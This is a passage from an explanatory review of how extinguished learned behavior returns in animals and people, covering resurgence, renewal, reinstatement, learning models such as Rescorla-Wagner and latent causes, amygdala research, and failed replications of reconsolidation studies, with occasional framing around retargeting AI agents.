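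On average across the four test trials, students who were tested immediately with a working second key did not go back to the first key. Delay alone brought back clicks on the first key, and so did failure of the second key alone. Together they had a larger effect of about 20 clicks a minute, close to the sum of the separate effects. On the first trial, however, neither delay nor failure of the second key alone produced a clear difference from the control group. The experimenters then used the average of all four trials, reasoning that students needed at least one trial to discover that the second key had failed. That reasoning is sensible, but the analysis is weaker because they adopted this measure after seeing that the first one did not show the separate effects.

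Other combinations can have larger effects. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues cite experiments in which people returned to the original context just as the replacement response stopped being rewarded. The old response came back more strongly than the sum of the two effects would predict.

Resurgence matters in the treatment of people who injure themselves or attack others. Therapists stop rewarding the destructive behavior and teach the person to ask for what it used to obtain, such as attention or a toy. According to *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, the person may then ask so often or at such inconvenient times that carers cannot always respond, and the destructive behavior may re-emerge. Therapists therefore use planned steps to reduce the reward for asking, but *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding*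 cites research in which resurgence followed as many as 76 percent of these reductions.

In *The Impact of Teaching Multiple Responses on Resurgence of Target Behavior*, the old response returned in most participants even after they were taught several replacements. Practice with losing the reward seems more useful. In *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025) report that earlier research reduced resurgence by alternating sessions in which the replacement earned a reward with equally long sessions in which it did not. Subjects therefore experienced the replacement going unrewarded during treatment, while the old behavior was also unrewarded.

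Learned adjustments to movement can also return. In a series of studies on human reaching, people learned to compensate for one disturbance of their arm movements, then trained for equally long on another until the first adjustment no longer showed. The experimenters withheld reward for a brief block of trials, then made every movement appear free of error so that people had no mistakes to learn from. The first adjustment came back, even when the experimenters had introduced the disturbances gradually, without a sudden rise in errors to signal that the situation had changed. They called this spontaneous recovery, but losing reward for the current movement triggered it, which makes it closer to resurgence.

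### When the cue or action gets a new outcome

Developers who retarget an agent usually reward something new, so the closest animal procedures are those that give an old cue or action a new outcome.

In counterconditioning, a cue that predicted one outcome comes to predict another of the opposite kind. A rat may first learn that a tone brings shock and then that the same tone brings food. Its fear declines and it begins to behave as it does when it expects food. *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning* reports that the fear returned in three kinds of test:

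- After the tone had brought shock in one context and food in another, a return to the first context revived the fear, and the response to food disappeared.
- When the rats waited 28 days after learning that the tone meant food, the fear came back.
- When they received shocks again in the context of the test, it also came back.

The first two effects also occurred when the training order was reversed. Rats that learned to expect food and then shock went back to expecting food, so the return does not depend on fear being unusually persistent. These experiments show that the first learning can survive a new and opposite outcome, but they do not establish the rate at which it returns.

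It is uncertain whether a new outcome protects better than simple extinction. In Rajagopal and Polk's simulation, less fear returns after counterconditioning than after extinction, both after a delay and in a new context. This is because they assume that pairing the cue with food forms a lasting link between the two, whereas extinction changes only the cue's link with the context, and that link fades. However, Anderson and colleagues mention a study in people in which counterconditioning made no difference to spontaneous recovery.

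Reversal learning swaps the outcomes of two cues or actions. *Role Played by the Passage of Time in Reversal Learning* (Goarin, Lingawi and Laurent, 2018) cites earlier findings that animals relearn the original arrangement faster than they first learned it, and that the original responses recover with time. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues cite experiments in which pigeons also returned to earlier patterns of choice between two rewarded options. But many reversal experiments begin with one rewarded signal and one unrewarded signal, then swap their outcomes. The first signal undergoes ordinary extinction, so its later recovery may reveal little about reversal.

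Goarin and colleagues avoided this by having both signals predict food throughout. One sound signaled that the left lever would produce one food, such as pellets, and another signaled that the right lever would produce the other, such as sugar water. For the reversal, they swapped the two sounds. The old response to each sound then went unrewarded, as an old behavior does in retargeting, but the rat could still get food by pressing the other lever.

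The experimenters then ran a devaluation test, in which the rats first ate their fill of one food. A rat that knows which food each sound signals should press less when it hears the sound for the food it has just eaten. Rats tested soon after the reversal did this. In rats tested 12 days later, the difference was significantly smaller. Two control groups that had no reversal, tested 12 or 24 days after the original training, still pressed according to the value of the food, so the age of the original training does not explain the loss.

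Goarin and colleagues conclude that the original arrangement interferes more with the new one as time passes. The rats that had been through the reversal also pressed the wrong lever more often than the control rats, which suggests that they still knew the old arrangement. A first experiment tested the same rats soon after the reversal and again two weeks later. At the later test, they still pressed the correct lever slightly more than the wrong one, but the value of the food no longer made a difference. Their low rate of pressing may have hidden an effect of the food's value, which is why the researchers ran the second experiment. If the result holds more generally, an experimenter who counted only correct choices could conclude that the new learning was intact when the animals' knowledge of what those choices produce had already weakened.

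## Unlearning, inhibition and inferred change as explanations of extinction

Unlearning is the simplest explanation of extinction, but it can't be the whole explanation. If the animal simply expected the outcome a little less each time it failed to come, until no expectation was left, nothing would remain to return in another chamber or after a delay. Unlearning may still play a part, and theories differ mainly over how much of the original learning it removes and what keeps the rest from producing a response.

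### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from errors of prediction. In their model each cue has a strength, V, and the animal's prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After a trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = a(R − ΣV)

Here R is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, ΣV is the summed prediction, and a is the learning rate. A cue with negative strength is an inhibitor, which lowers the prediction the animal makes from other cues.

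With a single cue and a learning rate of 0.3, the first rewarded trial raises the cue's strength from 0 to 0.30, and the second adds 0.3 of the remaining 0.70, for a total of 0.51. After ten rewarded trials the strength is 1 − 0.7^10, or 0.97. Each unrewarded trial then removes 30 percent of what is left, so ten of them bring it down to 0.03. Almost nothing remains to return, and if the reward came back, the animal would relearn about as slowly as it first learned. Cochran and Cisler (2019), in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, point out that many experiments contradict this.

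Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking Extinction*, list the return of extinguished behavior as a notable failure of the Rescorla-Wagner rule. But according to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, the failure arises only if the learner ignores its surroundings, and Rescorla and Wagner had included the surroundings in 1972. Suppose that extinction takes place in chamber B, and that B acts as a second, equally salient cue with an initial strength of zero.

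| Unrewarded trials in B | Strength of the cue | Strength of context B | Summed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.68 | −0.29 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.41 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.52 | −0.45 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.00 |

The cue and the context are both present on every trial, and the rule corrects both by the same amount because it calculates one error from their summed strengths. The context's strength starts at zero, so it becomes negative. Once the two strengths cancel, the animal predicts no reward and gets none, so the error is zero and learning stops, however many more trials follow. About half of the cue's strength remains, and the animal responds to the cue again as soon as it leaves context B.

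The proportion of its strength that the cue keeps depends on how salient the context is. If the animal learned about B only a third as fast as about the cue, the cue would keep a quarter of its strength. Any learner, animal or not, that corrects several inputs by a shared error can stop learning while its stored strengths still cancel each other out.

The simulations in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* amend the original rule so that predictions cannot fall below zero. Without this change, the context's −0.49 would produce a negative prediction between trials, when the rat sits in B without the cue. No shock would then be more than predicted, so the rule would move the context back toward zero. The cue would lose more strength on the next trial, and with enough trials both would end at zero. In an earlier experiment that supports this change, a cue that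 rats had learned as a signal of no shock kept its power after many presentations on its own.

With this amendment, the rule can also reproduce the usual ranking of the renewal designs. Suppose that training in chamber A leaves the cue at 0.8 and the chamber itself at 0.2. Extinction in B reduces the cue to 0.4. A test in A then gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and a test in a neutral chamber C gives 0.4. If extinction takes place in A instead, the summed prediction starts at 1 and the cue and the chamber each lose 0.5. The cue ends at 0.3, so a test elsewhere gives 0.3. In this example, ABA exceeds ABC only because A has some strength of its own, but Bouton and King detected no fear of the training chamber in their rats.

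This account also predicts reinstatement. If the animal receives two shocks in B without the cue, the chamber's strength rises from −0.49 to −0.19 and then to 0.11. Adding the cue's 0.49 raises the prediction in B from zero to 0.60. Shocks in another chamber would not change B's strength, which fits the finding that shocks usually have to occur where the animal is tested.

To produce spontaneous recovery, the modelers let only negative strengths decay. One experiment gives this assumption some independent support. After 35 days, a cue that signaled safety had lost part of its power, while the rats were still as afraid of the cue for shock. But decay of the context's inhibition cannot explain recovery when experimenters extinguish two cues in the same animal at different times and test both together. The context affects both cues equally, yet the animals respond more to the cue extinguished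 earlier. The decay model also implies that less fear should recover with time in tests outside the extinction context, where there was no inhibition to lose. As of 2022, the modelers knew of no experiment that had tested this.

### Tests of the context as an inhibitor

If the extinction context becomes a general inhibitor, it should affect other cues too. *Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure* describes two tests that psychologists usually require. In a summation test, the suspected inhibitor appears with another cue that normally produces the response, and should weaken that response. In a retardation test, the suspected inhibitor now signals the outcome, and the animal should be slow to learn this. Slow learning alone is not enough, because animals are also slow to learn about a cue they have often met without consequence.

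Gershman (2016), in *Context-dependent learning and causal structure*, reports that Bouton and Swartzentruber found in 1986 that the extinction context neither weakened responses to a separately trained cue nor slowed the learning of a new one. Gershman also notes a conflicting result from 2012. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* treats the context's inhibition as confirmed and suggests that familiarity may determine whether experimenters can detect it, since animals learn less about a cue the more often they have met it.

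Even if extinction contexts sometimes inhibit, general inhibition cannot explain the avoidance experiment by Campese and colleagues, in which a tone and a noise were extinguished in different contexts. The two-cue rule predicts that both sounds keep 0.49 and both contexts end at −0.49. Every pairing of a sound with a context then adds to zero, so the rats should have crossed equally often in all of them. But they crossed more often when they heard a sound outside its extinction context. An experiment on conditioned fear, with two cues extinguished in two places, had a similar result.

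The rule can account for these results if the combination of a cue with a context counts as a further cue. During extinction, the tone, the context and their combination would then share the correction equally, which leaves the tone at 0.65 and the other two at −0.32 each. If the tone sounds in the noise's extinction context, that context still subtracts 0.32, but the combination from the tone's own extinction is absent, so the prediction is 0.32 instead of zero.

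Under this repair, if combinations also count during training, some of the original learning belongs to the combination of the cue with chamber A, and the response should drop as soon as the animal leaves A. But rats' responses to Pavlovian cues generally do not drop. Modelers can avoid this prediction by assuming that animals begin to notice combinations only when a simple cue has proved unreliable, as it does in extinction. That assumption seems reasonable, but modelers added it to fit the results.

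### Selecting a meaning or inhibiting the response

In Bouton's account, the context only selects between the cue's two meanings, so it needs no strength of its own. The second meaning is an association with "no outcome", an idea that Dunsmoor and colleagues trace to John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall, who described extinction in 1980 as a new form of conditioning. Bouton added the dependence on context. His account can also explain the avoidance experiment. The tone means both "shock" and "no shock", but the rat recalls the second meaning only in the context where the tone was extinguished. In the context where the noise was extinguished, the rat falls back on what it first learned about the tone.

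Bouton's account covers more of the findings than the two-cue rule, partly because it is less precise. It has no standard mathematical form, so it does not predict how much behavior should return. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022) also point out, in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, that it does not specify when an animal will form a new association rather than revise the old one.

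It is also uncertain whether the first association survives intact. Dunsmoor and colleagues observe that spontaneous recovery is rarely complete and soon fades again. This could mean that extinction erased part of the original learning, or that the inhibition was strong enough to persist. An association may have several components, such as the sensory details of a shock and the emotion it evokes. Extinction could erase one component, inhibit another and leave a third unchanged.

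Alternatively, the chamber may come to inhibit the response directly, so that a rat presses less in B without having learned anything about food there. *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction* lists response inhibition as one of four possible causes of extinction. The others are that the animal detects a new rate of reward, that the situation without rewards no longer resembles training, and that an event the animal expected does not happen. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* describes extinction of lever pressing in terms closer to Bouton's, as learning that the response now leads to no reward.

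Direct inhibition would produce all three kinds of renewal, because leaving context B would end the inhibition wherever the animal went next. However, it should suppress the response whatever cue triggers it. In the avoidance experiment, the rats made the same crossing response to both sounds, and crossing had been extinguished in both contexts. Direct inhibition would therefore have been equal for the two sounds, so it cannot explain why the rats crossed more in response to one than to the other.

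Inhibition of the response is more plausible for ordinary lever pressing, where no separate cue tells the rat when to press. An experimenter could test this by teaching the rat elsewhere that the same lever now brings water. If chamber B blocks the movement itself, the thirsty rat should press less in B. The distinction matters for retargeting because an animal that has only stopped making one response may still expect the food and look for another way to get it.

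### Inferring that something has changed

As Dunsmoor and colleagues point out, an animal could draw several conclusions when a shock fails to follow a tone. The tone may no longer predict the shock, or may predict it less reliably. Or the tone may predict the shock as well as ever, but something else is temporarily preventing the shock. Any of these beliefs would reduce fear during extinction, but they differ in whether the animal should be afraid later.

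Latent-cause theories treat this choice as a problem of statistical inference. The animal assumes that a hidden cause produces the events of each trial, and it infers whether a familiar cause is still active or a new one has replaced it. David Redish and colleagues proposed an early version in 2007. In their model, one process learns the value of each state, and another decides which state the animal is in. Repeated results that are worse than expected make the second process more likely to create a new state. If it does, the rewarded state keeps its value, and the animal returns to it when it recognizes the training context.

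Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010), in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, recast this idea in terms of probability. Before each trial, a known cause has a weight equal to the number of past trials it produced, and a new cause has a small fixed weight. The animal then adjusts these weights according to how well each cause explains what the animal observes.

Suppose the old cause has produced 20 trials and omits the reward 5 percent of the time. A new cause has a weight of 1 and an unknown reward rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average chance that such a cause omits the reward n times in a row is 1/(n + 1). The comparison below assumes that a single cause produced the whole run of omissions.

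| Omissions in a row (n) | Old cause, 20 × 0.05^n | New cause, 1/(n + 1) | Probability of the new cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

After one omission, bad luck is still the better explanation, but after three the animal should be almost certain that something has changed. This example simplifies the 2010 model, which infers a cause for each trial separately. With these numbers, the full model would switch more slowly because it applies the old cause's larger weight again on every trial.

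A change of chamber speeds up the switch. If the animal allows for three possible chambers and considers them equally likely at first, then after 20 trials in A it gives B a probability of only 1/23 under the old cause, but 1/3 under a new one. One omission in B then raises the probability of a new cause to 0.79, compared with 0.33 when the chamber gives no information.

According to *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, the animal updates both the old and new causes, each in proportion to its probability. After the first omission in the table, two-thirds of the learning would therefore apply to the old cause and weaken its link with reward, but after the third, only 1 percent would. Extinction begins partly as unlearning and becomes almost entirely new learning once the animal decides that the situation is different.

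To see how renewal follows, suppose the animal has attributed 20 unrewarded trials in B to the new cause. At the start of a test, it knows which chamber it is in but not whether reward will come. Under the same assumptions about chambers, the probability it assigns to reward is about 0.90 in A, 0.50 in an unfamiliar chamber C and 0.09 in B. The value for C is intermediate because nothing there favors either known cause.

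Renewal in an unfamiliar place depends partly on what the animal assumes about new causes. Redish and colleagues gave new states a value of zero, so according to Gershman and colleagues, the Redish model predicts neither ABC nor AAB renewal. Gershman and colleagues' 2010 model starts a new cause with an even chance of reward. If an unfamiliar chamber makes the animal infer a new cause, the amount of renewal depends mostly on that starting assumption.

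Young rats provide better evidence. Rats that undergo both conditioning and extinction before about 22 days of age do not show ABA renewal, but rats older than that at extinction do. Gershman and colleagues reproduced this pattern by preventing their model from inferring new causes before that age. With only one cause available, the model has to average rewarded and unrewarded trials, so returning to context A makes no difference.

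The 2010 model cannot explain why a delay matters, because it counts past trials regardless of when they happened. Song and colleagues give recent trials more weight and never let the weight of an old cause fall to zero. Just after extinction, the safe cause is more likely because it was active most recently. After a long delay, the safe and dangerous causes are about equally likely, and some fear returns. In the model by Cochran and Cisler, beliefs about the current state drift back toward equal probabilities as time passes, and any visible change of place resets them at once. This explains renewal and spontaneous recovery in the same way, but with the reset alone, a return to A would restore no more fear than a move to C.

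### One theory for several roles of context

Researchers dispute whether a context adds to a prediction or selects among a cue's meanings, and there may be no single answer. In Gershman's 2016 theory, the learner infers from experience whether context is irrelevant, acts like another cue, or changes what the other cues mean. After training in one place, the learner cannot tell whether the place matters. After extinction in a second place, the idea that context is irrelevant no longer fits the events, and the idea that context changes the cue's meaning explains them with fewer assumptions than treating every context as a cue.

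Gershman tested the theory with 90 people who predicted whether foods eaten in particular restaurants would cause sickness. For one group, the same food caused sickness in both restaurants. For another, the harmful food differed between the restaurants. For a third, both foods caused sickness in one restaurant and neither did in the other. Everyone then judged an old food and a new food in an old restaurant and a new restaurant.

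The first group expected the harmful food to cause sickness anywhere, and the second expected this only in the old restaurant. The third distrusted even the new food in the restaurant where every food had caused sickness. The theory's predictions correlated with the choices at 0.92. A version that always treated context as another cue reached 0.88, a small difference overall. However, that version could not reproduce the second group's judgments. The idea that learners discover the role of context also fits the pigeon experiment by Peschken and colleagues.

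### How the accounts compare

The accounts agree on renewal in outline and differ more on the other forms of return.

| Form of return | Context as another cue | Context selects a meaning | Context inhibits the response | Latent causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Yes, but needs combinations when two cues have different extinction contexts | Yes | Yes, but the same for every cue that calls for the response | Yes; in a new place it depends on starting beliefs |
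| Spontaneous recovery | Only if inhibition decays | Yes, if time is a context | Only if inhibition decays | Only if the model takes account of time |
| Reinstatement | Yes, where the outcome reappeared | Yes, if expecting the outcome brings back the first meaning | Not without a further assumption | Yes, because the outcome points to the old cause |
| Fast relearning | Only outside the extinction context | Yes, if new pairings restore the training context | Possible, if the inhibition lifts quickly | Yes, if causes tend to persist between trials |
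| Slow relearning | No | Yes, if the animal still retrieves extinction | Yes | Possible after a long extinction |
| Resurgence | Not covered | Yes, if the replacement's reward was part of the context | Not without a further assumption | Yes, if that reward marked the new cause |

Relearning is a particular problem for the two-cue rule. In the extinction context, the contributions of the cue and the chamber cancel, so the prediction starts at zero and rises exactly as fast as it would for a new cue in a new place. The rule therefore allows a head start only in other chambers, and it does not explain why relearning is sometimes slower than initial learning.

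Latent-cause models differ in how quickly they predict an animal will expect reward again, depending on how they weigh past trials. If causes tend to persist from one trial to the next, the first reward or two should bring back the training cause and its nearly intact association. In the 2010 model, only the number of trials matters. After 20 rewarded and 100 unrewarded trials in one chamber, the extinction cause is still about five times as likely as the training cause when the next trial begins, even after a few new rewards. The animal would then be slow to expect reward again.

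This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute. The theory inspired gradual extinction, a procedure that reduced the return of fear, but Song and colleagues report that the original model could not reproduce the difference between this procedure and its control. The model did so only after they added assumptions, including that animals use the time between sessions to settle on the most likely sequence of causes and forget their uncertainty.

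Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, tested an assumption that they regard as common to all latent-cause models: what the animal infers during extinction determines whether the original learning survives. Their alternative is that an animal stores how often the cue came before the reward, and works out the forward prediction from that:

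P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Ordinary extinction reduces P(reward) to zero, which stops the behavior. No rewards occur, so the animal learns nothing new about what comes before them, and the stored link between cue and reward remains. Only rewards that arrive without the cue can weaken that link.

In their experiment, mice learned that each of two tones, A and B, brought sugar water half the time. One group then heard tone A without sugar until they stopped licking in anticipation. Another group had five daily sessions of the same kind, then sessions with only tone B, which still brought sugar half the time. Both groups then had extinction with B before the original arrangement resumed.

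The first group relearned both tones quickly. Under the latent-cause account, the second group should have done so too, because they had already had the same extinction with A. But they relearned A significantly more slowly than B. In another group, sugar without any tone slowed the relearning of both. These results are hard to explain with the models that Jeong and colleagues tested, because events days after extinction affected what survived it. They are weaker evidence that the original learning was gone, because animals can relearn slowly for other reasons.

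### Relapse as an adaptive strategy

All these accounts concern how extinguished behavior returns. Anselme and Güntürkün ask why animals evolved this behavior and argue that relapse looks like a failure only in a laboratory where the experimenter has removed the food permanently. In the wild, food that has run out often comes back, and an animal that never checked would miss it.

They compare spontaneous recovery to the way many foragers revisit feeding sites. Hummingbirds and bumblebees remember how long ago they visited a flower and time their return accordingly. In the laboratory, recovery weakens when the experimenter repeats extinction, and predators likewise spend less and less time in an area where their catches keep declining.

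Renewal resembles a move to a new feeding place. Foraging theory holds that an animal should leave a food patch when it yields less than the animal could expect elsewhere, so a change of place is a reason to try again. Reinstatement resembles the search that follows a single find. Seeds and fruit tend to occur in clusters, so finding one item makes it more likely that others are nearby. Anselme and Güntürkün liken resurgence to switching between foods, as honey badgers do when a search yields nothing.

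For fear, the argument rests on Dunsmoor and colleagues' observation that ignoring a real danger can harm an animal far more than reacting to a false alarm. If being caught off guard is a hundred times as bad for the animal as freezing, freezing is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 percent. Many safe encounters with a tone may not bring the chance below that, particularly in a place where the animal has never heard the tone before.

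Much of the evidence consists of parallels between laboratory and field, and Anselme and Güntürkün acknowledge that these are imperfect. A wild animal usually chooses when to change its surroundings, whereas an experimenter moves the rat. A poor patch still holds some food, whereas there is none during extinction. They also find ABA renewal hard to identify in nature, because natural changes such as nightfall or the arrival of a predator are seldom neutral and affect an animal without any learning. Comparing related species would be a stronger test. Those whose food does not grow back should show less spontaneous recovery than those whose food does.

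The adaptive explanation is compatible with any of the mechanisms, since natural selection could have favored whichever one brought animals back to food at the right time. But under this explanation, relapse depends on a history in which lost rewards often returned. A learner without that history could still show renewal, because shared error correction can leave part of the old learning in place. It would have no comparable reason to start responding again just because time had passed.

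## Whether the original learning can be weakened in animals

The return of an extinguished behavior proves that some of the original learning survived, but an animal could lose half of what it had learned and still show renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery. *Kinase and Phosphatase Engagement Is Dissociated Between Memory Formation and Extinction* lists Delamater and Westbrook (2014) among the supporters of the view that extinction erases part of the original learning, while new inhibitory learning suppresses the rest.

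Barad (2006), in *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition?*, also argues that both processes occur, but thinks the timing of extinction determines which one an experimenter will see. Extinction within minutes of training looks like erasure, while extinction that starts days later looks like a separate memory of safety that leaves the original fear intact.

### What partial recovery can show

Extinguished responses usually return below their original strength, and *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* treats this as a sign that extinction has weakened the original memory. Ordinary forgetting probably doesn't explain the shortfall in fear experiments because, as Barad notes, conditioned fear lasts a lifetime almost unchanged without intervention. However, inhibition left over from extinction could explain it.

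Suppose training gives a response a strength of 1, and the response returns at 0.6 in a renewal test. Extinction may have erased 0.4 of the original learning, with no inhibition acting in the test context. Or it may have erased nothing and added inhibition of 0.8, half of which carries over to the test context. Both would produce the same behavior in the test. If the response then rises to 0.9 after a long delay, erasure cannot have caused the whole shortfall. But if it stays at 0.6, that does not prove erasure, because some untried combination of conditions might still bring out more.

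Full recovery is also ambiguous, because a rat cannot freeze for longer than the test lasts. If half of the original learning is enough to keep it frozen throughout, losing the other half will not change the result.

### Fear neurons and extinction neurons

Much of the brain research concerns the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is central to learned fear. Signals about the tone and the shock meet in its lateral nucleus, and its central nucleus triggers the fear response. The basal nucleus lies between them in the circuit. *Context-Dependent Encoding of Fear and Extinction Memories in a Large-Scale Network Model* (Vlachos, Herry and colleagues, 2011) describes recordings from the basal nucleus that revealed two groups of neurons. After conditioning, "fear neurons" fired in response to the tone. During extinction in a second context, their response faded and "extinction neurons"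 began to fire instead. When the animals returned to the first context, the fear neurons suddenly became active again.

The sudden recovery of the fear neurons shows that extinction had not simply undone their training. But Vlachos and colleagues point out that some of these neurons' connections may have weakened during extinction. In their simulation of 4,000 neurons, the connections that carry the tone signal strengthen when tone and context signals arrive together, and weaken when only one arrives. The two groups of neurons also inhibit each other, and the context signal determines which one dominates. The simulated fear neurons therefore lose a little of their original learning during extinction, and the rest stays suppressed until the context changes.

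The context signal probably comes from the hippocampus, where different sets of neurons are active in different places, or reaches the amygdala through the prefrontal cortex. Anderson and colleagues cite a human study in which stronger connectivity between the hippocampus and the amygdala went with more spontaneous recovery, but this correlation does not show what caused the recovery.

The prefrontal cortex seems to help animals retrieve extinction. Lebron et al. (2004) studied rats with damage to its lower middle part. These rats extinguished their fear as well as undamaged rats on the first day but froze significantly more 24 hours later. A second measure of fear showed no significant difference, most likely because scores were already near their maximum. *Backward conditioning reveals flexibility in infralimbic cortex inhibitory memories* reviews experiments on the infralimbic cortex,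 which is part of the same area. Disrupting it during extinction led to more fear in later tests, and stimulating it improved the retrieval of extinction.

*Replication study on the role of dopamine-dependent prefrontal reactivations* found related evidence in people. An activity pattern that appeared in the prefrontal cortex during extinction recurred spontaneously afterwards, and these recurrences predicted how well participants later retrieved the extinction memory. Such findings are good evidence that extinction creates a memory of its own, but they do not show how much of the original memory remains.

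### Weakened connections in the amygdala

Experimenters have looked for weakening by measuring the connections that conditioning strengthens. An, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms*, compared rats after one, two and three extinction sessions. They recorded from the infralimbic cortex in living rats. In brain slices from other rats, they stimulated the fibers coming from the thalamus and measured the resulting current in lateral amygdala neurons.

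| Stage of training | Connection strength (picoamperes per microampere of stimulation) | Infralimbic response to the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.3 | Baseline |
| After conditioning | 8.8 | Baseline |
| After one extinction session | 6.7 | Raised |
| After two sessions | 5.6 | Baseline |
| After three sessions | 4.7 | Baseline |

One extinction session reversed about 59 percent of the increase that conditioning had produced. The average kept falling after that, though the three extinction groups did not differ significantly from one another. After one session, An and colleagues also found all five signs of inhibition that earlier research had identified, including the infralimbic response and the active extinction neurons, but these signs disappeared after repeated sessions.

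They also tested whether the rats still depended on inhibition. A day after the last extinction session, they used a toxin to destroy many of the intercalated cells, small clusters of neurons that inhibit the amygdala's output. This made rats that had received one extinction session freeze more than control rats, but not rats that had received several. The prefrontal damage studied by Lebron et al. had a similarly limited effect, since those rats could retrieve extinction after further training.

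An and colleagues conclude that extinction first inhibits the fear and then, with repetition, erases it. The evidence for weakened connections is strong, but they acknowledge that fear has returned after many sessions in other experiments. Tamai and Nakajima's rats, for example, showed full renewal after 112 presentations of the tone. Other brain regions may also store the fear, so it could return even after being erased in the amygdala. Alternatively, the amygdala may rebuild the lost connections, or some further form of inhibition may have replaced the five that faded.

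*Kinase and Phosphatase Engagement Is Dissociated Between Memory Formation and Extinction* cites separate evidence that extinction reverses structural changes the original learning made in neurons. The biological case for partial weakening therefore rests on more than one laboratory's measurements, but an experimenter who finds a weaker connection still has to show how it affects behavior.

The amygdala's role in the first learning may affect how well extinction works. In *The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction*, Meijer, Carpino and colleagues (2026) altered amygdala activity in human participants with focused ultrasound. They report causal evidence that the amygdala helps form threat memories that resist extinction.

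### Extinction soon after learning and early in life

The best-known behavioral evidence for erasure comes from experiments by Myers and colleagues on early extinction. When extinction began 10 minutes after conditioning, the rats' fear did not return with time (spontaneous recovery), in a new context, or after further shocks. When it began after an hour, some fear returned, but only spontaneous recovery was significant. When it began after 72 hours, all three forms of return were large.

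Barad connects this pattern to the biology of memory. Conditioning strengthens connections between neurons, and certain patterns of stimulation can reverse the strengthening, but only within minutes to an hour after it begins. Early extinction may use this process. In separate experiments, drugs that block a type of calcium channel prevented extinction when extinction training began an hour or more after conditioning, but had no effect when it began immediately. The two kinds of extinction therefore seem to differ in mechanism as well as in outcome. Still, some researchers have found the original memory intact after immediate extinction.

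*Behavioral and neural bases of extinction learning in Hermissenda* reports a similar result in a sea slug. The slugs experienced light together with rotation and became slower to move toward light. Some underwent extinction 15 minutes later. Their behavior returned to the level of control animals, and they showed no spontaneous recovery in tests up to 72 hours after training. The researchers describe the memory as severely weakened or possibly erased, and a test of spontaneous recovery alone cannot support a stronger conclusion.

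*Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* cites studies in which simple extinction erased fear in young mice but not in adults. The absence of renewal in very young rats is consistent with this, but these rats may also be poor at distinguishing between two chambers. They would then carry their extinction learning from one chamber to the other, and their fear would stay low even if the original learning were intact. Tests with new shocks or a long delay are more informative at this age because they do not require the animal to recognize a place.

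### Recalling a memory before extinction

The fears people bring to a therapist are usually years old, so extinction within minutes of learning is rarely possible. A more practical idea is to make an old memory changeable again. In 1968, Misanin and colleagues briefly exposed rats to a cue they had learned to fear the day before, then gave them electroconvulsive shock. The rats later showed no fear of the cue. Certain drugs that disrupt memory have similar effects when given shortly after such a reminder. The usual explanation is that recall makes a stored memory unstable and the brain must then stabilize it again, a process called reconsolidation.

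In 2009, Monfils and colleagues applied this idea to extinction. According to *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans* (Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues, 2020), rats were exposed to the feared cue once, without shock, and then had ordinary extinction within six hours. Their fear did not return after a month, after new shocks or in a new context, but fear did return in rats that had extinction outside the six-hour window.

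Schiller and colleagues reported the same effect in people in 2010. Participants saw a blue and a yellow square, one of which sometimes came with a mild shock to the wrist. A day later, one group saw that square once without a shock, as a reminder, and went through extinction 10 minutes later. A second group waited six hours after the reminder, and a third went through extinction without one. The experimenters measured fear by the skin's sweat response. On the third day, fear had recovered in the second and third groups but not in the first. The members of the first group who returned a year later also resisted reinstatement.

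Chalkia and colleagues cite six rodent studies that replicated these results and six that did not, and the human studies they cite are split about as evenly. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kredlow, Unger and Otto estimated a small and statistically insignificant benefit over ordinary extinction for fear in animals (g = 0.21, where g is the difference between groups in standard deviations). *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* reports that their estimate for people was 0.40. For animals that had learned about rewards, the benefit was large and significant.

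Most of the failed human studies had changed the original procedure, so Chalkia and colleagues set out to copy it. They registered their plan in advance and recruited enough people to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a benefit with an effect size of 0.53, smaller than the 0.73 in the original experiment. The final sample had 62 people who received the reminder and 62 who did not. Fear returned a day later in both groups. It recovered slightly more in the reminder group, by 0.17 standard deviations, a difference well within chance. Shocks on the third day reinstated fear equally in both groups.

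By a rough calculation, a sample of this size cannot rule out a benefit of up to about 0.2, but it can rule out the 0.40 of the meta-analysis. The replication also revealed a problem with the original experiment. When Chalkia and colleagues applied its published rules for excluding people who had not learned or extinguished the fear, they had to exclude far more people than the original article reported. Schiller and colleagues had in fact judged participants' recordings by eye. They published corrected rules in 2018, but three participants they had included failed these rules and nine they had excluded met them.

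*Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size* reports another failed replication, with at least 66 participants compared with 18 in the original study. Each person learned to fear two cues and received a reminder of only one. Later shocks reinstated fear of both cues equally, as measured by both skin response and pupil size. The original study had tested for recovery separately for each cue and had not reported a direct comparison between them. This is weak support for its conclusion, because one result can be significant and the other not even when the two barely differ.

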